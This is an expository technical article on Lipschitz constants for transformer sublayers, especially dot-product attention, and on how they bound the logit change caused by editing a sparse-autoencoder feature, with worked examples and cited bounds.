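# Lipschitz bounds on how feature edits change a transformer's logits

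## What would it mean to bound the effect of a dictionary feature?

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number K such that any two outputs differ by at most K times the distance between their inputs. It measures worst-case sensitivity. If the constant is 3, two outputs are never more than three times as far apart as their inputs. In machine learning, this one number can be used to prove claims about infinitely many inputs, such as that no change to an image below a certain size will flip a classifier's answer.

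Many interpretability researchers describe a language model's internal state as a sum of learned directions, called dictionary features. To find out what a feature does, they add or remove it and watch how the output changes, but this only shows its effect on the prompts they test. A Lipschitz constant for the rest of the network would limit how far the output can move on any prompt, for any edit of a given size.

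### The residual stream and the logits

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention unit, which mixes information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

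Each attention or MLP unit computes F(x) from the vector x it receives and adds the result back, so x becomes x + F(x). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. A sublayer is one attention or MLP unit together with its addition, so a block has two sublayers. Most recent models also normalize the vector in each sublayer. Pre-LN models do this before the unit's computation, and post-LN models do it after the addition.

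After the last block, the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives the logits, one score per token. Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives the probabilities of the next token.

Because each unit F adds its output to the stream, a change made to the stream at some depth carries forward along the identity path and also alters what every later unit adds. The change in the logits is the sum of these effects.

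### Features and feature edits

Single coordinates of a model's activations are rarely interpretable. A sparse autoencoder looks for better units. It is a small network that researchers train on stored activations of the model. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of fixed directions, with those numbers as the weights. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. On an average token fewer than 300 features were active. (Transcoders, a related method, learn directions by imitating an MLP's output from its input. The arithmetic of an edit is the same.)

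The rebuilt vector is never quite the original. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, keep the difference as a term of its own, which makes the decomposition exact:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is its activation on this input, b is a fixed bias and ε is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. In their autoencoders, trained on the small model Pythia-70M, ε accounted for between 1 and 15 percent of the variance. In those of Templeton and colleagues, the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent, so ε could account for up to 35 percent.

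A feature edit changes one activation and leaves everything else in the equation alone, ε included. To set feature i to a chosen value c, Templeton and colleagues split the stream into reconstruction and error, alter the one activation in the reconstruction, add the old error back and run the remaining layers. The bias, the error and all the other features cancel when the old stream is subtracted from the new one:

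x′ − x = (c − fᵢ)vᵢ

Changing a feature's activation from fᵢ to c is an edit of length |c − fᵢ| times the length of the feature's direction vᵢ. Only this product matters, so an autoencoder can have unit-length directions or long directions with small activations. Removing the feature sets c = 0, which subtracts fᵢvᵢ. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removes a set of features by subtracting the sum of these terms over the set.

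There are two reasons to keep ε fixed. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) gives the practical one, that subtraction preserves the parts of the stream that the autoencoder never captured. The reason that matters for a bound is that deleting ε could easily change the stream by more than the intended edit does. Feeding the model the edited reconstruction alone would make both changes at once, and an error with 10 percent of a vector's squared length is still 32 percent as long as the vector.

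### Global, bounded-domain and local constants

In symbols, K is a Lipschitz constant for f if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖

for all x and y in the domain, where the double bars mean Euclidean length. Strictly, the name belongs to the smallest such K, written Lip(f), and any larger K is an upper bound on it. If the domain is the whole input space, the constant is global. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, give tanh(x) and αx as functions that have a global constant. The exponential function has none, because its slope grows without limit.

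The function f(x) = x² has no global Lipschitz constant because its slope grows without limit. On the interval from −3 to 3, its slope is at most 6 in magnitude, so its bounded-domain constant is 6. At x = 1 its slope is 2, which is its local constant there. When x moves from 1 to 3, the output rises from 1 to 9, a change of 8. The bounded-domain constant gives an upper limit of 6 × 2 = 12, which is loose but correct. Multiplying the local constant by the distance gives 2 × 2 = 4, which is less than the actual change. The local constant describes only infinitesimal changes, so it does not limit the effect of a feature edit, which has a finite size.

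For functions of many variables, the Jacobian replaces the slope. It is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The local constant at a point is the Jacobian's operator norm there, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For Euclidean length, that norm is the matrix's largest singular value, or spectral norm. A differentiable function's global constant, if it has one, is the supremum of the Jacobian's norm over all inputs. The same holds on a bounded convex set, because the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. A linear map has the same Jacobian everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of its matrix.

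Usage of "local" varies. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), uses it for a constant that holds throughout a ball around some input. In the terms above, that is a bounded-domain constant, and it does support claims about finite edits inside the ball.

The largest ratio of output change to input change found by sampling edits, even thousands of them, is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant K. It can't certify a limit on the effect of every edit, because an untested edit may have a larger ratio. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), which uses the Lipschitz constant of a network segment to predict which features stay active after an intervention, states explicitly that a sampled maximum is only a lower bound.

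### Multiplying layers

Computing the exact constant of a deep network is hard. For fully connected networks the problem is already NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. The usual way round is the composition rule. If h runs first and g second, then

Lip(g∘h) ≤ Lip(g) · Lip(h)

The composition g(h(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most Lip(g) Lip(h), because g stretches the gap between h(x) and h(y) by at most a factor of Lip(g), and that gap is at most Lip(h) ‖x − y‖. Applying this rule across a whole network shows that the network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, which is called the product bound. The constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, so a residual sublayer x + F(x) has a constant of at most 1 + Lip(F), where the 1 comes from the identity path.

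Kim and colleagues remark that the product bound is not necessarily tight, and two small matrices are enough to see why.

```
W1 = | 4  0 |        W2 = | 1  0 |
     | 0  1 |             | 0  2 |
```

Consider a network that computes W2 · ReLU(W1 · x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. W1 multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, while W2 doubles the second and leaves the first unchanged. Their spectral norms are 4 and 2, so the product bound is 4 × 1 × 2 = 8. The true constant is 4, because the network multiplies a positive first coordinate by 4 and a positive second coordinate by 2, and sets negative coordinates to zero. The product bound is too large because the composition rule multiplies the largest stretch of each layer, even though the two layers stretch different directions most.

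One feature in the toy network could be the unit vector (0, 1), active with strength 3 on the input (1, 3). Removing it moves the input to (1, 0) and the output from (4, 6) to (4, 0), a change of 6. The true constant gives a limit of 12 on this change, and the product bound gives 24. Adding three units of the same feature to the input (1, −5) gives (1, −2). The output stays at (4, 0) because ReLU sets the second coordinate to zero both times. The limits are still 12 and 24.

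The bound is therefore loose for two reasons. First, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants can give a larger number than the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Second, even the exact constant has to cover the worst input and the worst direction, and a given prompt and feature are usually not that worst case. In a real transformer, the first reason alone can make the bound enormously loose, because the excess compounds with every sublayer.

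### The target inequality

The statement to aim for is

change in logits ≤ K × |activation| × length of direction

where "activation" means the amount added or removed, and K is a Lipschitz constant of the part of the network that comes after the edit. Layers before the edit do not enter, because their outputs are the same with and without it. An edit late in the network thus has fewer layers to pass through than an early one.

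If K is a bounded-domain constant, the domain has to contain the stream both before and after the edit. This restriction matters for steering experiments. Templeton and colleagues found that interesting effects typically required clamping a feature outside the range it reached on the autoencoder's training data, and they usually used values between −10 and 10 times the observed maximum. A constant derived for ordinary activations is not guaranteed to hold at those values.

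Each edit was also applied at every token position, which makes it longer. The remaining layers take the whole sequence of vectors as input, so the edit's Euclidean length is measured across all positions. The same edit at n positions is √n times as long as at one.

"Change in logits" can mean several things. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) separates scalar readouts of a model, such as a logit difference, from vector-valued readouts, such as the logits of four answer options. We distinguish three outputs here.

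A single logit can change by no more than the norm of the change in the whole logit vector, so any bound on that norm also applies to each logit. The bound for one token's logit can be tighter if the last step uses only that token's row of the unembedding matrix, because the row's length is at most the spectral norm of the whole matrix.

A logit difference, such as the one between "are" and "is", can change by at most √2 times the norm of the change in the logit vector. The factor arises because one logit may rise while the other falls. Researchers often prefer to measure this difference. Marks and colleagues, for example, score a feature's influence on subject-verb agreement by the difference of two log-probabilities, which equals the logit difference because softmax divides both exponentials by the same sum. Logit differences also determine which token ranks highest. If the leading token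 is ahead of every rival by more than √2 times the bound on the change in the logit vector, it will still be ahead after the edit.

The model's final output is the next-token distribution, which is the softmax of the logits. Luo and colleagues prove that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1/2, where earlier papers had used 1, so the probability vector moves at most half as far as the logits. This movement also has a range cap, a limit that holds for an edit of any size because the output lies in a bounded set. Here the cap is √2, the largest possible Euclidean distance between two probability distributions. Once the logit bound exceeds 2√2, or about 2.83, the Lipschitz bound on the distribution is weaker than this cap.

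The size of the change in the whole logit vector can also overstate an edit's effect on the output probabilities. Adding 1 to every logit changes no probability, but with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens it moves the logit vector a Euclidean distance of √50,257, about 224.

### An upper limit on influence, and nothing else

Proving the inequality with a small K would show that the feature, at this strength, cannot move the output by more than the stated amount on any prompt in the domain. This would be a strong negative result, because an auditor could rule out a large influence without searching for a prompt that reveals it.

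An upper bound on a feature's effect would not show that the feature has any influence. The toy network's second edit had no effect, even though its limit was 12. Templeton and colleagues warn that a feature in a real model might also respond consistently to something in the text and still have no function in the network. An upper bound cannot distinguish such a feature from an important one. It also cannot rank features, because K does not depend on the direction of the edit, so every unit-length feature with the same activation gets the same limit.

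The bound applies to a feature's vector, whatever meaning someone has assigned to the feature, and the vector depends on the dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that if activations all lie along one line, x = av, with v of unit length, infinitely many sparse autoencoders reconstruct them with zero error. The paper's construction uses two directions on opposite sides of v, each at an angle θ to it, whose components perpendicular to v cancel in the sum.

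To rebuild av, each of the two features must contribute a vector of length |a|/(2 cos θ), which is 5|a| when cos θ = 0.1. Removing one of them is then an edit five times as long as the activation it came from, and this length grows without limit as θ approaches a right angle. The target inequality would hold for all of these dictionaries but give a different number for each, even though the model and its activations are the same.

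### A running example

A transformer shaped like the smallest GPT-2 serves as the example for comparing bounds. The default configuration in Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation has a residual stream of width 768, twelve blocks and a vocabulary of 50,257. The twelve blocks contain 24 sublayers. These are pre-LN, meaning that each sublayer receives a normalized copy of the stream and adds its output to the stream itself. The normalization is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is 0.00001 in GPT-2 and is unrelated to the autoencoder's error term. LayerNorm then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which the example sets to 1.

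The feature has a direction of unit length and an activation of 10. The edit removes it at one token, before the first block, so K has to cover all 24 sublayers as well as the final LayerNorm and the unembedding that follow them in GPT-2. The target inequality becomes

change in logits ≤ 10K

An edit of length 10 is large but not unreasonable. A 768-dimensional vector whose coordinates have a root-mean-square (RMS) size of 1 has length √768 ≈ 27.7, so the edit is about 36 percent as long. Some bounds use the max-token RMS norm, which is the largest RMS size of any token's vector in a sequence. The edit has size 0.36 in that norm.

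K would have to be small for these bounds to be useful. A logit difference can change by up to 14.1K, so a token that leads its nearest rival by 5 logits is certain to keep the lead only if K is below 0.35. The distribution can move by up to 5K, which is less than the largest possible movement, √2, only if K is below 0.28. These are strict requirements for an edit that must pass through the whole network, and the first unit it reaches is dot-product attention, which has no global Lipschitz constant.

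## Why does dot-product attention have no global Lipschitz constant?

Dot-product attention computes weights by comparing tokens with one another, then uses those weights to average the same tokens. Both steps multiply one function of the input by another, and such products can get steeper as the input grows, as x² does. Kim and colleagues proved that the steepness of attention has no limit, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

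### How a head computes its output

An attention unit consists of several heads that run side by side. A head receives one vector per token, x₁, …, xₙ, and multiplies each by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The score of token j for token i is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the head's width d:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Softmax turns the n scores for token i into weights Pᵢ₁, …, Pᵢₙ. The head's output at token i is the average of the values with these weights:

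outputᵢ = Pᵢ₁v₁ + … + Pᵢₙvₙ

The unit then joins the outputs of its heads and multiplies the result by one more matrix. In the smallest GPT-2, each unit has twelve heads of width 64.

### The proof for one-dimensional tokens

The argument is easiest to follow when every token is a single number. The query and key matrices are then numbers too, and one constant a, which must not be zero, can stand for both. The score becomes a·xᵢ·xⱼ. Kim and colleagues set the value matrix aside, because it is a linear map and has a finite constant of its own. What remains is

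fᵢ = Pᵢ₁x₁ + … + Pᵢₙxₙ

A global Lipschitz constant would bound the norm of the Jacobian, so one entry that can become arbitrarily large is enough to rule it out. The proof uses a diagonal entry, which is the rate at which token i's output changes as its own input changes.

Token i affects its own output in three ways. Its query enters every score, its key enters its score with itself, and its value is one of the numbers in the average. Each of these contributes one term:

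∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ = a·Varᵢ + a·Pᵢᵢ·xᵢ·(xᵢ − fᵢ) + Pᵢᵢ

Varᵢ is the variance of the tokens when token j has probability Pᵢⱼ. This term comes from xᵢ's role as the query. If xᵢ rises by a small amount δ in the query, the score of each token j rises by a·xⱼ·δ. Softmax then shifts weight towards the tokens whose scores rose more than average, and the weight of token j changes by Pᵢⱼ·a·(xⱼ − fᵢ)·δ. Multiplying each change by xⱼ and adding them up gives the resulting change in fᵢ, which is a·Varᵢ·δ.

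Now let xᵢ = 0. All of token i's scores are zero, whatever the other tokens are, so each weight is 1/n. The middle term vanishes and the last one equals 1/n, which leaves

∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ = a·Var(x₁, …, xₙ) + 1/n

This is now the ordinary variance of the tokens. The other tokens can be arbitrarily far apart, so the entry is unbounded and f has no global Lipschitz constant.

### Three tokens, and steps of finite size

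For the tokens (0, R, −R) with a = 1, the mean is 0 and the variance is 2R²/3, so the entry for the first token is 2R²/3 + 1/3. This entry equals 67 when R = 10 and 6,667 when R = 100.

The large slope matters because it lasts long enough to move the output most of the way to R. The table shows what happens when the first token moves from 0 to a small multiple of 1/R while the other two stay fixed.

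| New value of first token | Output, R = 10 | Output ÷ step, R = 10 | Output, R = 100 | Output ÷ step, R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/R | 5.8 | 58 | 57.5 | 5,752 |
| 2/R | 8.5 | 42 | 85.1 | 4,255 |
| 3/R | 9.5 | 32 | 94.8 | 3,160 |

The output starts at 0, so the second and fourth columns also give the size of the change. With R = 100, a step of 0.03 moves the output by almost 95. The scores of the two distant tokens are R and −R times the first token's value, so a step of 3/R makes them 3 and −3, and softmax then puts about 95 percent of the weight on the token at R.

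Larger edits can also change the output by an arbitrarily large multiple of their length. In the running example, the edit moves the first token from 0 to 10, so its length is 10. When R = 1,000, this moves the output from 0 to almost exactly 1,000, about 100 times the length of the edit. When R = 10,000, the change is about 1,000 times the length of the edit. The output is an average of the tokens, so it cannot exceed R, but this limit also grows with R.

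### Which part is responsible?

Softmax and the value map each have a global Lipschitz constant, so neither explains why dot-product attention lacks one. Softmax has a constant of 1/2 in Euclidean length, and *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) extends this to every p-norm, a family of ways to measure a vector that includes Euclidean length, the sum of the absolute coordinates and the largest absolute coordinate. The value map has a constant because it is linear.

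When a token's vector changes, its query and key both change, and the attention score multiplies them. Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021), in *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*, point out that this makes the score a quadratic function of the input, and quadratic functions have no global Lipschitz constant.

Replacing the dot-product score with a Lipschitz function would not by itself give attention a global Lipschitz constant. Dasoulas and colleagues bound the derivative of a general attention layer by the sum of two terms, one proportional to the length of the longest input vector. This term remains even when the score is linear in the input, such as when the query is a fixed parameter of the model. A small example shows that the slope of the layer itself, and not just the upper bound, can grow with the input. Let the fixed query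 be (1, 0) and the tokens (0, R) and (0, −R). Both scores are zero, so the tokens get equal weight and average to zero. If the first token moves to (t, R), the second coordinate of the output becomes R·tanh(t/2), whose slope at t = 0 is R/2.

The slope grows like R in this example and like R² in the proof. The proof's extra factor of R comes from the query-key product. The factor common to both comes from multiplying the attention weights by the tokens, because shifting even a little weight between two distant tokens moves their weighted average a long way.

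### Biases, other norms, several heads and masks

The proof still holds when a model adds a learned bias to each query and key, as GPT-2 and many others do. With a query bias, a token at zero no longer has a zero query, but the proof needs only the query to be zero. Kim and colleagues therefore choose xᵢ so that its product with the query matrix cancels the bias, which is possible whenever that matrix has full rank. In a head shaped like GPT-2's, this puts 64 conditions on a vector with 768 coordinates, which leaves a 704-dimensional family of solutions. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) notes that a key bias leaves the attention weights unchanged, because it adds the same amount to all of a token's scores and a common shift does not change softmax's output.

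The theorem holds for every p-norm because of the same diagonal entry. A step of size 1 along that entry's coordinate has length 1 in every p-norm, and the Jacobian maps it to a vector whose length is at least the entry's absolute value. The Lipschitz constant is also infinite when activations are measured by the max-token RMS norm, because switching norms changes the constant by at most a fixed factor when the number of tokens and the width are fixed.

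For tokens that are vectors, a covariance matrix replaces the variance, and its diagonal entries are again unbounded. Kim and colleagues then extend the result to multi-head attention, arguing that its output is a linear combination of the heads' outputs. This assumes that the heads do not cancel. Two identical heads with opposite output matrices would sum to zero, which has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but there is no reason to expect this in trained weights.

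GPT-2 also masks its attention, so each token's average includes only that token and earlier ones. The last token's average still includes the whole sequence, so with the order (R, −R, 0), its output and slope are the same as without the mask. The residual connection adds 1 to that slope, which doesn't change the conclusion.

### How common are the steep inputs?

The theorem proves that steep inputs exist but doesn't show how often they occur in real text, and a trained model may be far less sensitive on ordinary prompts. Kim and colleagues tested trained weights by adjusting the input to maximize the norm of the Jacobian, and the norm kept rising. This confirms that steep inputs exist for trained weights too, but the optimizer could choose inputs that no text would produce.

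Castin and colleagues show that the quadratic growth is rare. For almost every sequence of n tokens, if all the tokens are multiplied by a large enough R, the local constant is at most √n times the spectral norm of the value matrix. The scores grow like R², so softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token, and the variance shrinks exponentially fast. The exceptions, which together have zero volume, are sequences in which some token has a tie for its highest score. The sequence (0, R, −R) is one of them, because the first token's three scores are equal at every R.

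But a feature edit has a finite size and can cross the steep region in one step. With R = 100, let the first token move from −0.1 to 0.1. The local constant is only about 1.45 at both ends, yet the output goes from almost −100 to almost 100, a change about a thousand times the length of the step. A Lipschitz bound must hold for such edits, so it has to account for the steep region between the two ends, however thin it is.

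### Bounded inputs, and a route without Jacobians

The proof relies on tokens that can lie arbitrarily far apart. If the inputs stay in a closed, bounded set, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant there, as any continuously differentiable function does. For this reason, *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) works with constants on restricted sets of inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) adds that the restriction matters little in practice, because the set of possible inputs is finite and therefore bounded. That is reasonable for prompts, but the domain must also contain the residual stream after the edit.

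In *On the Regularity of Attention*, Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021) derive a Lipschitz constant for bounded domains using a different method, which they began developing in *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020). They treat a sequence as a probability distribution with mass 1/n on each of the n tokens. For a given query, attention reweights this distribution in proportion to the exponential of the score, replaces each key with its value, and takes the mean of the result.

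The 1-Wasserstein distance compares two sequences, treated as distributions, by the smallest average distance that mass must travel to turn one into the other. It is defined even for sequences of different lengths, so it can measure the effect of deleting a word, which a Jacobian cannot do directly.

Their bound is the product of a constant for each operation. The important one belongs to the reweighting:

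2 · (L₁ + L₂) · diameter / ε

Here L₁ and L₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the exponentiated score in the query and in the key, the diameter is the diameter of the domain, and ε is the minimum of the exponentiated score on that domain (unrelated to the earlier uses of ε). For one-dimensional tokens between −R and R with a = 1, both L₁ and L₂ are R·exp(R²), the diameter is 2R and ε is exp(−R²). The other two operations contribute a factor of 1, so the whole bound is 8R²·exp(2R²), which is about 59 when R = 1 and about 6 × 10⁸⁹ when R = 10.

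The bound becomes infinite as the domain grows, but it might be loose, so this does not prove that attention has no global constant. Vuckovic and colleagues therefore rely on Kim and colleagues' theorem for the negative result. The three-token example also works in the distance that Vuckovic and colleagues use. Moving one of the three tokens changes the input distribution by a third of the step and the output distribution by a third of the output's movement, so the ratio stays the same.

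For R = 10, the Lipschitz constant in this distance is between 67 and 6 × 10⁸⁹. Kim and colleagues warn that knowing that a function is Lipschitz is not useful if its constant may be very large. Certifying a feature edit requires a much narrower range.

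## How large is attention's constant when its inputs are bounded?

Castin and colleagues prove an upper bound on attention's Lipschitz constant that comes to 346 for any three one-dimensional tokens between −10 and 10. The three-token example gives a lower bound of 67, so the true constant is known to within a factor of about five. However, the upper bound grows with the number of tokens, and real prompts have far more than three.

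### A bound for n tokens

Suppose that no token's vector is longer than R, which the normalization in each sublayer guarantees in practice. Castin and colleagues fold a head's query matrix, its key matrix and the division by √d into a single matrix A, so the score of token j for token i is the dot product of Axᵢ and xⱼ. With V for the value matrix and double bars for the spectral norm, a masked head with n tokens satisfies

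Lip ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · (‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n)^½

(Their theorem for unmasked attention has 4n + 1 in place of n + 1, but its proof gives n + 1 there too.)

The proof bounds the local constant at every input in the domain. Let the tokens change by ε₁, …, εₙ, with a combined Euclidean length of 1. To first order, token i's output changes by V times

Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ(xⱼ − mᵢ)(Axᵢ · εⱼ) + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼεⱼ + CᵢAεᵢ

where mᵢ and Cᵢ are the mean and covariance of the tokens under token i's attention weights. The terms come, in order, from the tokens' roles as keys, values and queries.

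The variance of the tokens is at most R² for any attention weights. For a single output, the key and query terms therefore each have norm at most ‖A‖R², and the value term has norm at most 1. A token's query affects only its own output, while its key and value can affect all n outputs. Squaring these bounds and summing over the outputs gives at most ‖A‖²R⁴ for the queries, n‖A‖²R⁴ for the keys and n for the values. The factor √3 comes from the inequality (a + b + c)² ≤ 3(a² + b² + c²).

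If ‖V‖ = 1, ‖A‖R² = 100 and n = 1,024, the longest sequence GPT-2 accepts, the bound is √3 · (10,000 × 1,025 + 1,024)^½, or about 5,500. Nearly all of it comes from the keys, and without their contribution the bound would be about 180.

The value of 100 is, if anything, low. Castin and colleagues estimated R²γ, where they compute γ from the eigenvalues of A and γ never exceeds ‖A‖. On real text, R²γ was on the order of 100 to 1,000 in GPT-2 and in BERT, which reads text in both directions. If ‖A‖R² were 1,000, the bound would be 55,000.

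Everything above applies to one head. The constant of a whole attention unit is at most the sum of its heads' constants, each multiplied by the norm of that head's output matrix. For twelve heads with the numbers above and output matrices of norm 1, this bound is about 67,000.

### How much of the bound can an input reach?

Castin and colleagues also prove a lower bound, for unmasked attention whose value matrix is the identity:

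Lip ≥ √(n − 1) / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−2γR²))

Here γ is the magnitude of A's most negative real eigenvalue or one eighth of its largest real eigenvalue, whichever is larger. The right-hand side is at least √(n − 1)/2 when n ≤ 1 + exp(2γR²). If γR² = 100, n can be as large as about 10⁸⁷ tokens, so the condition always holds in practice.

When A has a large negative eigenvalue with unit eigenvector u, the input behind this result has one token at Ru and all the others at −Ru. Each of the others gives almost all of its attention to the lone token. If the lone token moves a small step, the other n − 1 outputs move by the same step, so the combined output change is √(n − 1) times as long in Euclidean norm. Any valid Lipschitz bound covering these inputs must therefore grow at least as fast as √n.

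For n = 1,024, the lower bound is only 32, far below 5,500, because it counts only the lone token's role as a value. An input chosen to exploit the keys closes most of the gap. Let A be −a times the identity, with aR² = 100, and let v and w be perpendicular unit vectors. Place the first two tokens at Rv and −Rv and the other 1,022 at Rw. Each token at Rw gives the first two a score of 0 and every token at Rw a score of −100. It therefore splits its attention evenly between the first two, and its output is zero.

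If the first token moves a small distance δ in the direction w, its score falls by 100δ/R for each of the other 1,022 tokens. Each of them then shifts a weight of 25δ/R from the first token to the second. Those two tokens are 2R apart, so each output moves by 50δ. Together, the 1,022 outputs move 50 × √1,022 ≈ 1,600 times as far as the first token did. The same result holds with a causal mask, because the first two tokens come before the rest.

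For these numbers, any bound that depends only on ‖V‖, ‖A‖, R and n must therefore be at least 1,600, so a better proof could improve on 5,500 by a factor of 3.5 at most. A much smaller bound requires more information about the weights or the input. For example, if all the tokens are identical, the local constant is 1.

### A bound that ignores the sequence length

Castin and colleagues give a second bound that holds for any number of tokens:

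Lip ≤ ‖V‖ · (1 + 3‖A‖R²) · exp(2‖A‖R²)

This bound treats the sequence as a probability distribution, as Vuckovic and colleagues do, and has the same exponential form as theirs. When ‖A‖R² = 1, it equals about 30, which is smaller than the √n bound for sequences of more than 145 tokens. When ‖A‖R² = 100, it is about 2 × 10⁸⁹, which is smaller than the √n bound only for sequences of more than 10¹⁷⁴ tokens.

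The exponential growth in the bound can actually occur. If n is close to exp(2γR²), a sequence with one token at one point and all the others at another has a constant of about ½γR² · exp(γR²) or more. This takes far more tokens than real prompts contain, so the √n bound is the relevant one for them.

### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues computed local constants on ordinary text in BERT, with and without a causal mask, and in GPT-2, both trained and randomly initialized. They cut *Alice in Wonderland* and a set of news articles into sequences of 2 to 100 tokens, ten for each even length, and recorded the vectors entering a chosen attention layer. They then found the largest singular value of the layer's Jacobian by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Jacobian and its transpose. This let them avoid building the Jacobian, which has 76,800 rows and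 columns at 100 tokens.

In BERT and in the randomly initialized GPT-2, the local constant grew roughly as n^¼, where n is the length of the text. Making a text 16 times as long about doubled the constant, compared with a fourfold increase in the worst case.

They then fed the same layers constructed inputs, with one token at one point and all the others at a second point, and the constant grew faster, as √n. In BERT, these tokens had about the same norm as tokens from real text, so the faster growth came from their arrangement rather than their size. In the randomly initialized GPT-2, growth reached √n with tokens of norm 100, compared with 27.7 on real text, and was slower with smaller norms.

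The trained GPT-2 was an exception, as its local constant could grow faster than √n on ordinary text. Castin and colleagues attribute this to its learned position embeddings, which make the typical norm of a token's vector depend on sequence length, even after LayerNorm. This does not contradict the theorem, which holds R fixed while n grows.

These results suggest that attention's local constant on text is usually well below the worst case, at least up to 100 tokens. They cannot be used to certify an edit, because they are measurements of local constants.

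### Softmax comes close to its worst case on real text

Using the attention weights themselves can give a smaller constant. The argument starts from softmax's Lipschitz constant of 1/2, for which Nair gives a short proof. At weights p₁, …, pₙ, the Jacobian of softmax has pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on its diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere. The absolute values in row i add up to 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most 1/2, with equality when pᵢ = 1/2.

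The largest such row sum is the matrix's operator norm under the ∞-norm, and the largest column sum is its operator norm under the 1-norm. The matrix is symmetric, so the two are equal, and an interpolation inequality extends the bound of 1/2 to every p-norm in between. The Euclidean constant approaches 1/2 when two tokens share almost all the weight equally.

Nair also ran 100 prompts from each of two question sets through GPT-2 and the newer Qwen3-8B, adding small random changes to the attention scores. The largest ratio of output change to input change was 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3-8B. Some attention distributions on ordinary text are therefore almost as sensitive as any distribution can be, and nobody can lower the constant by assuming they do not occur. These ratios are maxima over every head, layer and token, so a typical distribution may be much less sensitive.

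### A bound that uses the attention weights

*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* replaces the worst case of 1/2 with an estimate for the distribution at hand. If p₁ and p₂ are now the largest and second-largest weights, the spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian is at most

p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂)

The paper compares the new formula with two simpler bounds: 2p₁(1 − p₁), from Nair's row sums, and p₁, from a standard theorem on eigenvalues. In the vision transformer ViT-L, the new formula had a mean relative error of 0.035, while the simpler bounds had errors of 0.85 and 20.19.

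The formula shows that attention is insensitive to small changes in the scores when it is nearly one-hot, meaning that one token has almost all the weight. That token is so far ahead that a small change in the scores barely changes its weight. The formula gives about 0.02 for p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, compared with 0.5 for p₁ = p₂ = 0.5.

For a whole head, the paper bounds the local constant by

‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖μ)

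where P is the matrix of attention weights, X is the matrix with the tokens as its rows, and μ is the largest softmax Jacobian norm among the n distributions. Near-one-hot attention makes μ small but leaves ‖P‖, which carries the tokens' role as values. If all the tokens attend to the same one, ‖P‖ is √n.

Whether this bound is above or below 5,500 depends mostly on ‖X‖. If the tokens all lie along one line at length R, then ‖X‖² = nR², and with μ = 1/2 the bound is about 102,000. If they point in random directions in 768 dimensions, ‖X‖² is about 4.6R² and the bound falls to about 500. The paper computed its bound on 5,000 images in ViT-L, at 196 tokens per image, and on 100 images in the vision part of Qwen3-VL-4B, at 1,500 tokens per image. It was tighter than the earlier bounds in both models. However, the comparison used the looser 4n + 1 version of Castin and colleagues' bound, and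 neither test involved text under a causal mask.

The bound holds at only one input, which is a more serious limitation for feature edits. To certify an edit, μ would have to cover every point between the original and edited inputs, including any where attention is split between two tokens and μ is close to 1/2.

The paper also turns its formula into a training penalty called JaSMin. The simplest version takes the logarithm of the largest value of p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂) in each head and sums these over all heads and layers. This pushes attention towards distributions that are either nearly one-hot or spread over many tokens. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a vision transformer trained with the penalty had 18.9 percent accuracy under a strong attack on its inputs, compared with 13.1 percent without it. Accuracy on unattacked images fell from 91.1 to 88.8 percent.

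A milder, ratio-based version of the penalty preserved ordinary accuracy and reached 15.5 percent accuracy under the same attack. It does not apply directly to language models because, under a causal mask, the first few tokens have too few others to attend to, so the ratio becomes unbounded.

### Measuring the most affected token

The factor √n arises because Euclidean length adds up changes across tokens. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) instead uses the max-token RMS norm, which measures only the largest change to any one token. An average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them, so averaging cannot increase this norm, however many tokens there are.

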